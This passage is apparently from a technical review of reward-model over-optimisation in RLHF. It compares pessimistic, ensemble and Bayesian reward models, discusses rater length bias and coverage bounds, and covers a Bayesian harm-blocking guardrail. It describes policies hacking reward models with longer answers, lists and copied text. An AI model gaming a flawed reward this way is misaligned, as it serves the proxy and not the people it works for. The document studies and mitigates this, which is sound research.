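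Zhang and colleagues tested their max-min method, AdvPO, on larger models. The policy and proxy each had 7 billion parameters, and the gold model had 13 billion. They used one dataset of dialogues with an assistant and one of Reddit summaries. They set the KL coefficient to zero to provoke the worst over-optimisation. Over 1,500 steps, the gold score under ordinary PPO rose and then fell on both datasets, while under AdvPO it stayed high.

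AdvPO also kept the policy close to the reference policy, as a KL penalty would, and this experiment doesn't show whether a KL penalty that kept it equally close would have produced the same gold score. Zhang and colleagues found that their uncertainty estimate grew along with the gap between proxy and gold scores, as it should. On the summaries, the estimate from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which took roughly as much memory, did not.

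A third approach delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model, PURM, that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. PURM predicts the probability that response A beats response B by averaging sigmoid(z) over a normally distributed z with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ(A)² + σ(B)². They split four public preference datasets in half, then trained the proxy on one half and a second reward model, to stand in for the true reward, on the other.

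A 3-billion-parameter policy trained against an ordinary reward model began to lose true reward after about 1,500 steps, while one trained against PURM began to lose it after about 3,000. An ensemble of five reward models delayed the fall only slightly. The PURM run also reached a higher peak, so stopping the ordinary run at its best point would not have matched it. When asked how to get clothes for free, the final policy trained on the ordinary reward lectured the user about the immorality of taking things, while the one trained with PURM suggested thrift shops and second-hand websites.

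The penalty in PURM isn't based directly on the standard deviation. It is k times the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of up to 10,000 earlier responses. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the overlap is

exp(−(difference in means)² / (8σ²)).

Suppose every earlier response has a mean reward of 0, and every response has σ = 1. A new response with the same mean has an overlap of 1, so it loses 10 points when k = 10, the value that worked best. A response that scores 4 has an overlap of 0.14 and loses only 1.4. The penalty is smallest for responses whose scores are furthest from the rest, including any that the reward model badly overrates. This may be why PURM only delays the fall in true reward. The measured uncertainty rose early in training and later declined, so it didn't serve as a growing warning before that fall.

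### Pessimism against a KL penalty

Coste and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of pessimistic rewards with a KL penalty. With flipped labels, a single reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to stop over-optimisation, which substantially reduced the gold score. The minimum rule and the variance penalty needed a coefficient of only 0.01, with no notable loss in gold score. At every KL coefficient they tried, these two rules matched or beat the average result of a single reward model. The advantage was largest at low coefficients, where the KL penalty alone restrains the policy least.

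Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, asked whether pessimism could replace the KL penalty altogether. Their method, called PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

(average score of its own best-of-64 winners − average score of reference responses) + w × loss on the comparisons.

The first part lowers the scores of whatever the reward model currently favours. The loss on the comparisons stops the model from lowering scores that the data support, and w sets how much that loss counts. Xu and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts. People provided the preference labels, but a 32-billion-parameter language model judged the results by comparing each summary with one written by a person.

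| Reward model | KL penalty during training | Win rate against human summaries | Final KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward clearly prevented the collapse that ordinary PPO suffered without a KL penalty. It didn't clearly beat the penalty, since the two best policies differ by 0.6 percentage points. Combining the two reduced the win rate by about four points compared with using either alone, which is consistent with too much caution. The last row shows that a policy can move very far from the reference without getting worse, so KL divergence is a crude measure of the risk of over-optimisation.

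PET helped more in best-of-n sampling, where it raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% at n = 64. But the ordinary reward model wasn't yet being over-optimised in that test, because its win rate was still rising, from 28.4% at n = 16 to 34.2% at n = 128. PET's gain must therefore come from ranking ordinary responses better, not from preventing a fall in win rate.

Too strong a penalty can stop the policy from learning anything. When Sun and colleagues raised k from 10 to 100, the policy failed to find a stable strategy. Without the penalty (k = 0), PURM did slightly better than the ordinary reward model, so most of its advantage came from the penalty and a little came from how they trained it. They don't report a comparison of different KL coefficients.

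### A prior that changes the mean reward

A Bayesian reward model can also help by giving better mean rewards. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the reward as a sum over 1,024 factors, each multiplied by a weight that all responses share. The factors and weights are non-negative, and the prior is meant to keep most of them close to zero. Duan and colleagues hope that superficial features such as length will end up in factors with negligible weight. Although the method learns a distribution over rewards, the paper doesn't describe subtracting a penalty for uncertainty during policy training, so it isn't a test of pessimism.

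For best-of-n, Duan and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on 40,000 comparisons from a public collection. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which other researchers had trained on the same collection, as the true reward. For n up to 405, selecting responses with the ordinary reward model led to over-optimisation, while the Bayesian model's score stayed in line with the true reward.

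The method reduced the reward model's bias towards length but didn't remove it. One benchmark contains pairs in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. On these responses, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly rose from 33.6% to just about 36%, so it still scored the worse response higher in most pairs.

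Duan and colleagues also trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO and tested them on eight standard benchmarks. They report that Llama 3.1's average accuracy rose from 62.8% to 75.0%, but the eight scores they list for the original model average 67.5%, which makes the gain 7.5 points instead of 12. Almost five of those points come from one trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. A short round of preference training is unlikely to have taught the model so many facts, so the increase may reflect a change in how it phrases or formats answers. For the other policy, the listed scores give a gain of only 0.2 points, and four of the five alternative reward models led to a higher average.

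### What gold-model tests leave out

Gold-model experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the assumed model of human choice is wrong. All the labels come from one network's scores, so they contain no circular preferences, differences in taste or habits shared by raters.

Flipping labels at random makes the test harder but not much more like human choice. After Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, the labels favoured the better response about 75% of the time, regardless of how much better it was. Bradley–Terry can't match this exactly, because in that model a larger gap in reward always produces a larger majority. The misspecification is harmless, though, because most labels on every pair still favour the better response, and if every pair has the same number of labels, the fitted rewards put all the responses in the correct order.

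The same holds for Zhang and colleagues' labels. They drew each label from the Bradley–Terry formula and then flipped 30% of them at random, which turns a probability p into 0.3 + 0.4p. A 90% preference becomes 66%, but a majority never becomes a minority. In Case 2, by contrast, the worse response wins 70% of the votes because the raters like longer responses.

Experiments scored by a gold model can't reveal that model's own biases either. The gold model learned from people's choices, so it may favour long answers, in which case extra length would count as a real improvement. The experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues are a little closer to practice, because their proxies learn from existing preference data instead of labels generated by a gold model. But the reward model used as the truth learned from the same sources, so both models probably share any bias common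 to all the raters.

Sun and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on systematic error, although they didn't train a policy in it. They reversed a growing share of the training labels and measured the reward model's uncertainty. Uncertainty was highest when they had reversed about half the labels, because the labels then conflicted most, and it declined after that. With every label reversed, the labels were consistently wrong, and the reward model was confident in the opposite of what people preferred.

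The results of Xu and colleagues also fit this pattern. Besides the summaries, they trained policies to continue film reviews in a positive tone. One language model both labelled the training pairs and scored the final reviews, so a single scalar reward did generate the data. On this task, PET without a KL penalty scored 98.3, against 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for direct preference optimisation. On the summaries, which people labelled, PET was almost level with ordinary PPO. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. The theoretical guarantee for PET also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

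A gold-model experiment could easily include a wrong model of human choice. The researchers would add a hidden length bonus to the gold scores when generating labels and leave it out when scoring the policy. None of the policy experiments described here did this.

### Tests with human judgements

In two of the studies, people judged the trained policies. Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies in pairs, on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped. If its verdicts conflicted or it judged the pair a tie, three people voted. All the methods used a KL coefficient of 0.05.

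| AdvPO against | Dialogues: win / tie / loss | Summaries: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31% / 49% / 20% | 75% / 7% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 39.5% / 25% | 55% / 6% / 39% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 33% / 30.5% | 74% / 9% / 17% |

AdvPO beat ordinary PPO on both datasets, by a wide margin on the summaries. Much of that margin seems to come from the summary dataset's high-quality reference responses. When ordinary PPO used them too, AdvPO's lead fell from 57 points to 16. If the two methods were equally good, a lead of at least 16 points on 100 posts would occur by chance about one time in ten. Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparison between ordinary PPO and AdvPO without reference responses, which would show what pessimism contributes by itself.

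The AdvPO experiments also used different rules to choose each method's final policy. For PPO, the chosen version was the one with the highest reward on validation prompts. Only the learned reward model was available to calculate that reward, so this rule can select a policy that is already over-optimised. For AdvPO, the chosen version had a high reward and an uncertainty that hadn't kept rising. AdvPO therefore benefited from a form of early stopping that the baseline lacked. A fairer test would apply the same uncertainty check to ordinary PPO and tune its KL coefficient.

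In a smaller human evaluation by Duan and colleagues, two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the trained Llama policy and the original model. One preferred the trained policy on 52% of pairs and the original on 42%. The other preferred the trained policy on 50% and the original on 20%. This suggests that training improved the answers, but the comparison was only with the model before training, and a policy trained on an ordinary reward model might have improved as much.

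### Separating the learning rate from the penalty

None of these experiments varied the learning rate η separately from the penalty coefficient k. The ensembles have no explicit η. Yang and colleagues varied k but gave the data full weight, Sun and colleagues varied only k, and Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the plausible set.

In PET, the weight w does both jobs at once. Suppose the reward is linear and the loss is approximately quadratic, with curvature matrix D. If a policy's average features differ from the reference by g, the lowest value of the PET objective for that policy, apart from a constant, is

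average reward relative to the reference − g'D⁻¹g / (2w).

This is a variance penalty. Multiplying the loss by η is equivalent to multiplying w by η, so an experiment that varies only w cannot separate the effect of the posterior's width from the effect of the penalty's strength.

Duan and colleagues varied a coefficient related to η, but measured only the reward model's accuracy. Their coefficient, which they also call η, multiplies the KL divergence from the prior, so it works in the opposite direction to a learning rate. Because they average the loss over comparisons, their preferred value of 0.00001 corresponds to a learning rate of 2.5 for the shared weights with 40,000 comparisons and 0.25 with 400,000. The posterior is therefore narrower than the ordinary Bayesian posterior on the smaller dataset and wider on the larger one.

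To isolate the effect of η, a researcher could use a Bayesian linear head, keep the prior fixed, and compare four settings with a variance penalty:

| Setting | η used for the mean reward | η used for the variance | Penalty coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 1 | 1 | k |
| Wider posterior only | 1 | 0.1 | k |
| Stronger penalty only | 1 | 1 | 10k |
| Full power posterior | 0.1 | 0.1 | k |

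As in the politeness example, the wider posterior and the stronger penalty differ mainly on features that no comparison covers. A difference between their gold scores would show that changing η has an effect that changing k can't reproduce. Comparing the wider posterior with the full power posterior would show how much the shift in the mean matters. The researcher would need to repeat both tests for a range of k, and tune an ordinary reward model's KL coefficient and stopping point to the same extent.

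Best-of-n would make the search practical, because the researcher could generate the responses once, as Yang and colleagues did with their 12.5 million, and only rescore them for each combination of η and k. Reinforcement learning would be necessary only for the most promising settings. Calibration on existing pairs, which *RewardUQ* measured, couldn't replace this test.

The labels should include errors for which the theory predicts different results. If the researcher copies some raters' votes ten times, as in Case 1, lowering η for those votes alone should do better than any single value of k. If the labels contain a hidden bonus for length, as in Case 2, moderately lowering η should hardly help.

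## Errors that a wider posterior does not reach

The proof of pessimism's guarantee assumes that the true reward function is among the plausible ones, and a wrong model of human choice can make that assumption false.

### The guarantee and the step that fails

Let π̂ be the policy that the max-min rule chooses for a set S of plausible reward functions, and let V(π, r) be a policy's average reward under the reward function r, relative to some reference responses. If the true reward function r* is in S, then

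V(π̂, r*) ≥ minimum over S of V(π̂, r),

because the minimum over a set can't exceed the value at any of its members. The policy's true value is therefore at least its worst-case value.

The guarantee also limits how far π̂ can fall short of any other policy π. The rule chose π̂ for its worst case, so that worst case is at least as high as π's. For a linear reward, π's worst case lies k standard deviations below its estimated value, and its true value lies at most k standard deviations above the estimate. Together these give

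V(π̂, r*) ≥ V(π, r*) − 2k × (standard deviation of π's average reward).

If π is the best policy, the shortfall depends on how precisely the comparisons determine π's reward, not on how uncertain the rewards of bad policies are.

Zhu and colleagues prove that training on the estimated reward alone can fail where the pessimistic version is close to optimal. Suppose one response has a true reward of 1, estimated with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a hundred others have a true reward of 0, each estimated with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the hundred estimates averages 2.5, so a policy trained on the estimates usually picks a response with a true reward of 0. Subtracting three standard deviations from each estimate lowers that response's score to about −0.5 and the good one's to about 0.7, so the policy usually picks the good one.

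If r* is outside S, π̂ still has the best worst case over S, but its value under r* may be lower than that worst case. r* can be outside S because no function in the reward class matches it, or because a wrong choice model has centred S on a different function. In both cases, if some function in S overrates π̂'s responses by at most ε on average, π̂'s true value is at least its worst-case value minus ε. But ε depends on the trained policy's responses, which nobody has labelled.

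### Case 2 under a pessimistic reward

In Case 2, the raters' liking for length turns a true gap of −0.3 into an estimated gap of 0.85. The posterior standard deviation is 0.022, so even a bound five standard deviations below the estimate is 0.74. Every plausible reward function gives the longer answer, A, the higher score.

Suppose the developer uses the variance penalty that Hahami and colleagues recommend, variance/(2β), with β = 0.05. The penalty lowers answer A's score by 0.005 points relative to B's. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer, the trained policy makes A about 21 million times as likely as B, compared with 23 million times without the penalty. Training on the true rewards would have made B about 400 times as likely as A.

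The error also extends to answers that nobody compared. Suppose the learned reward is linear in length, and call the difference in length between A and B one unit. An answer L units longer than B has an estimated advantage of 0.85L and a penalty of 0.0048L², so its pessimistic reward rises until L is about 89. If quality actually falls by 0.3 points per unit, an answer at that point is nearly 27 points worse than B. The KL penalty might stop the policy sooner, but the uncertainty penalty would help very little. At η = 0.1, the pessimistic reward still rises until L is about nine. With a penalty of one standard deviation, it has no maximum, because the penalty and the estimated advantage both grow in proportion to L.

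### Reward hacks that survive ensembling

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found errors of this kind in reward models trained on human-labelled data. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times, giving 25 reward models at each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with their source. Each ensemble combined five reward models, either from the same pretraining run or from different ones.

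On the two tasks with preference labels, the 25 models' accuracy on familiar data had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. An ensemble can use this kind of disagreement. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the reference policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining runs to 90%.

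But under reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes in the policies' writing that ensembles didn't prevent:

- About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied much more of the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter.
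- Those summaries also left out more of the numbers.

All the members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so their disagreement gave no warning.

These changes seem to have more than one cause. People slightly preferred longer summaries in the Reddit data, so a posterior fitted to those labels should concentrate on reward functions that favour length. Lists, however, were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models apparently extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. A posterior with an explicit prior might be wider there, but they didn't test one.

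Their plots of the five changes use the ensemble's mean reward, which isn't pessimistic. Subtracting a standard deviation would probably have made little difference, because the rule for combining rewards mattered little in the best-of-n tests and the mean was usually best or nearly best. The evaluation also shows that shared data can hide errors. A larger reward model trained on the same labels detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, a separate language model that had never seen them.

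### How optimisation amplifies a spurious component

A small error in the reward can have a large effect on the policy. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the learned reward as

α × q + (1 − α) × s,

where q is the probability that a response is acceptable and s is a spurious feature that the preference data reward. After training with a KL penalty, the total probability of all responses with a given q is proportional to

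reference probability × exp(αq/β) × average of exp((1 − α)s/β),

where the average is over the reference policy's responses with that q. If s were always zero, the last factor would be 1. When β is small, a few responses with a very high s can dominate the average, even if the reference policy almost never produces them.

In Gans's example there are three possible responses and α is 0.6.

| Response | Reference probability | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Learned reward |
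|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, the learned reward correlates positively with acceptability, so a test on ordinary responses would make it look useful. The average acceptability is 0.743. As β approaches zero, the policy gives only response 3 and the average falls to 0.4. Evaluating the formula between these extremes produces the familiar rise and fall:

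| β | Probability of response 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |

Light optimisation mostly moves probability from response 2 to response 1, which is an improvement. Response 3 becomes the most likely only when β is low enough for its 0.02 advantage over response 1 to outweigh its rarity.

Whether pessimism helps depends on why the learned reward includes s. At β = 0.01, if the reward of response 1 were certain, a posterior standard deviation of only 0.02 for the reward of response 3 would cancel its advantage. The reward of a response that makes up 2% of the reference policy's output could easily be that uncertain. But if raters consistently reward s, and the comparisons include enough responses that have it, every plausible reward function will include s. Gans recommends a larger KL coefficient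 when the reward may be wrong, which limits amplification in either case but also limits improvement.

### Bounds that allow for a wrong reward

Some guarantees don't need the reward model to be right. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between a policy's measured objective and its true one. Part of the difference comes from using a finite number of prompts and responses, and part from clipping extreme values when estimating the KL penalty. The rest is the reward model's average error on the policy's responses, which is at most

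C × (root-mean-square error on the training distribution).

The coverage coefficient C is the square root of the average squared ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability in the training distribution. The proof rewrites the policy's average error as the average, over the training distribution, of this ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most C times the root-mean-square error on the training distribution.

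C grows quickly with optimisation. In best-of-n sampling from the training distribution, the ratio is n × v^(n−1), where v is the share of responses that score lower. The average of its square is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, and C is the square root of that average. With n = 1,000, C is about 22, so to guarantee an average error below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model would need a root-mean-square error below 0.0045.

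The bound can also be very loose. For a policy that always gives response 3 in Gans's example, C is 7.1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.22, so the bound is 1.5. That is more than the whole scale, and the actual error is only 0.24. Tang and colleagues also point out that developers usually can't observe the training error in this formula, because it compares the learned reward with the true one and the labels record only preferences.

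A sharper bound is possible if the list of hypotheses includes the truth. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that blocks an action if it is too likely to cause harm. The guardrail ranks theories of the world by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate of the probability of harm is the highest one given by any remaining theory. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate.

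The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. If the true theory generates the data, this reciprocal never increases on average, so the chance that the posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ.

A related result holds for Gibbs posteriors when no theory is true. If the data are independent, this proof works with the pseudo-true parameter in place of the truth, provided η is small enough to meet Grünwald and van Ommen's condition. The pseudo-true parameter then stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, but the bound covers only the harm that this parameter predicts. In Case 2 the pseudo-true reward scores the longer answer higher, so a guardrail meant to block answers worse than B could let A through. Lowering η can keep the best available theory in the set, but it can't add a theory that wasn't among the original candidates.

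Even when the true description is among the candidates, the guarantee can require extreme caution. Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chooses between ten slot machines, where a payout above a threshold causes an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely descriptions of the payouts, so a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005. At low values of α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent had few explosions but earned very little.

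### Sets of distributions when no hypothesis is true

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's AI alignment research, assumes that the true hypothesis is not among those the agent considers. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that this is normally the case, because the world is more complex than any hypothesis an agent can compute. An agent also can't contain a perfect model of a world that includes it.

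Leaving the true hypothesis off the list can be harmless or disastrous. Suppose a statistician assumes that coin flips are independent with an unknown bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the estimated bias settles at one half, which is a reasonable approximation. If the coin instead produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate never settles. At the end of each run, the statistician gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that won't occur in the next run.

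The proposed alternative is a credal set, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) defines as a closed convex set of probability distributions. The agent evaluates each action by its lowest expected value over the set. With a credal set, the agent can allow a range of probabilities for anything unknown without weighting the values in that range, while a Bayesian has to choose a single probability.

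Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. A very good predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. The player wins $1.10 for a correct answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may refuse to bet. A Bayesian who treats Omega's choice as unrelated to the answers expects to gain five cents per bet. But if there is a question the player will get wrong, Omega asks it. The player is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and so loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An agent whose credal set includes every way Omega might choose will refuse to bet.

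Training a policy against a reward model has a similar effect to Omega's choice, because it selects the responses that the reward model overrates.

In Case 2, a statistician could use a credal set for the raters' habits, assuming only that the difference in length adds between −1.2 and 1.2 to the log-odds of choosing A. The 10,000 votes then imply a true gap between about −0.35 and 2.05. This range contains the correct value of −0.3, and its lower end is negative, so the max-min rule no longer favours A. More votes won't narrow the range. Unlike a lower η for the whole dataset, the credal set needn't affect comparisons between answers of equal length.

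This approach has considerable drawbacks. Under this credal set, if two answers differ as much in length as A and B do, a preference with less than 77% of the votes has no effect, even if it is entirely about quality. The agent that refuses Omega's bets would also refuse them if a coin chose the question, and would lose the five cents per round. The guarantees are also weaker. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) measures a learner against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which the paper describes as an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight.

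The statistician also has to choose the set. If she had limited the habit to 0.8 in either direction, the worst case for A would still be positive and the policy would choose it. Using a credal set requires assuming only that the truth lies inside the set, not that some hypothesis is exactly true. This assumption is easier to satisfy, but checking it from the votes is just as hard.

### Where the spread is informative

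A posterior's width is still useful, because much over-optimisation happens far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how well pairs of reward models agreed about a policy's responses every 2,000 training steps. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs. The policy was therefore moving towards responses with a larger spread in reward estimates. Penalising that spread can resist the drift, as the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues did.

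Lowering η also has a safe limit under the max-min rule. At η = 0 only the prior remains, with a mean of zero for every weight of a linear reward and the same variance in every direction. Any policy whose average features differ from the reference policy's then has a negative worst-case reward relative to that policy, so with a KL penalty the best choice is the reference policy. A developer who sets η too low therefore loses the benefit of training but doesn't end up with a policy worse than the starting point. Some other pessimistic rules lack this property. For example, a variance penalty on raw rewards would favour responses whose features are close to zero, whether or not the reference policy produces them.

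Above that limit, η works like a threshold for statistical significance. If responses differ in only one feature, the max-min rule changes the policy only when the estimated weight is more than k standard deviations from zero. In Case 2, the weight on length is 39 standard deviations from zero at η = 1, and this number shrinks in proportion to the square root of η. With k = 2, the policy stops favouring length once η falls below about 0.0027. But at that setting, the policy also ignores any genuine 70% preference based on 10,000 or fewer votes.

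### Moving the centre

Removing a shared error requires changing the estimate itself. A robust loss, such as squared loss, is the easiest change to make, but it can discount bad labels only if other comparisons let the model confidently predict the opposite preference. Suppose answer A is longer than answer B. Four raters in five judge on quality alone and choose A 43% of the time, while the fifth always picks the longer answer, so A gets 54% of the votes. Without other comparisons that favour B, log-loss and squared loss both reproduce that percentage and rank A first, even though most of the raters are unbiased.

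Reweighting the existing comparisons can help when the reward class is too simple. In an earlier example, quality stopped rising at 400 words, but the reward model could only fit a straight line. If the training answers range from 100 to 600 words, the fitted line keeps rising. Once the policy writes only answers of more than 400 words, giving more weight to comparisons between long answers flattens the line. In effect, this replaces the pseudo-true parameter for the old responses with the one for the new responses.

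Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to language models. They train a policy for a while, then retrain the reward model on the original labels, weighting each comparison by

(probability of both responses under the current policy) / (probability of both responses under the original policy).

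Training then continues against the new reward model, with the KL penalty measured from the current policy. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference summaries, as measured by a gold reward model, rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with this method. Tuning PPO's KL coefficient didn't close the gap.

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the weights. In a separate run, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and moving the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5% without any reweighting. The full method reached 68.6% after one correction of the reward model and 71.7% after two. The weights were also nearly uniform, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to reduce their variance. Even if the new policy made a pair of responses e^100 times less likely, this exponent alone would reduce the pair's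 weight by only about 10%.

Reweighting can't correct for rater bias. The probability that a rater prefers one response to the other appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the exact weight, so it cancels. In Case 2, A still gets 70% of the votes after reweighting. Reweighting also can't supply missing comparisons, so if every training answer had fewer than 400 words, it wouldn't flatten the line.

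New labels on the policy's own responses can fill that gap. Even votes from the same biased raters would probably stop the runaway growth in Case 2, because people who like a somewhat longer answer are unlikely to want one 89 units longer. But the bias would remain at ordinary lengths. The labels also have to contain new information. In tests by Ackermann and colleagues, an earlier method that retrains the reward model on synthetic labels for the policy's responses did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings.

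A richer model of human choice deals with the bias directly. In Case 2, the statistician could model the log-odds of choosing A as the true gap plus an unknown effect of length, and give each a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The votes determine only their sum, which is 0.85. The posterior for the true gap then has a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the correct value of −0.3 is about one standard deviation from the mean. The standard deviation stays at about 0.71 however many votes come in, so a pessimistic rule would remain cautious about length. Comparisons between answers of equal length keep their full weight.

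This posterior still leans towards A, and its width depends on the prior for the length effect. To measure that effect, the developer could collect 1,000 votes on pairs that differ as much in length as A and B but are equal in quality. The estimated gap would then move to about −0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Such pairs are hard to produce because someone has to judge them equal in quality without being influenced by their length.
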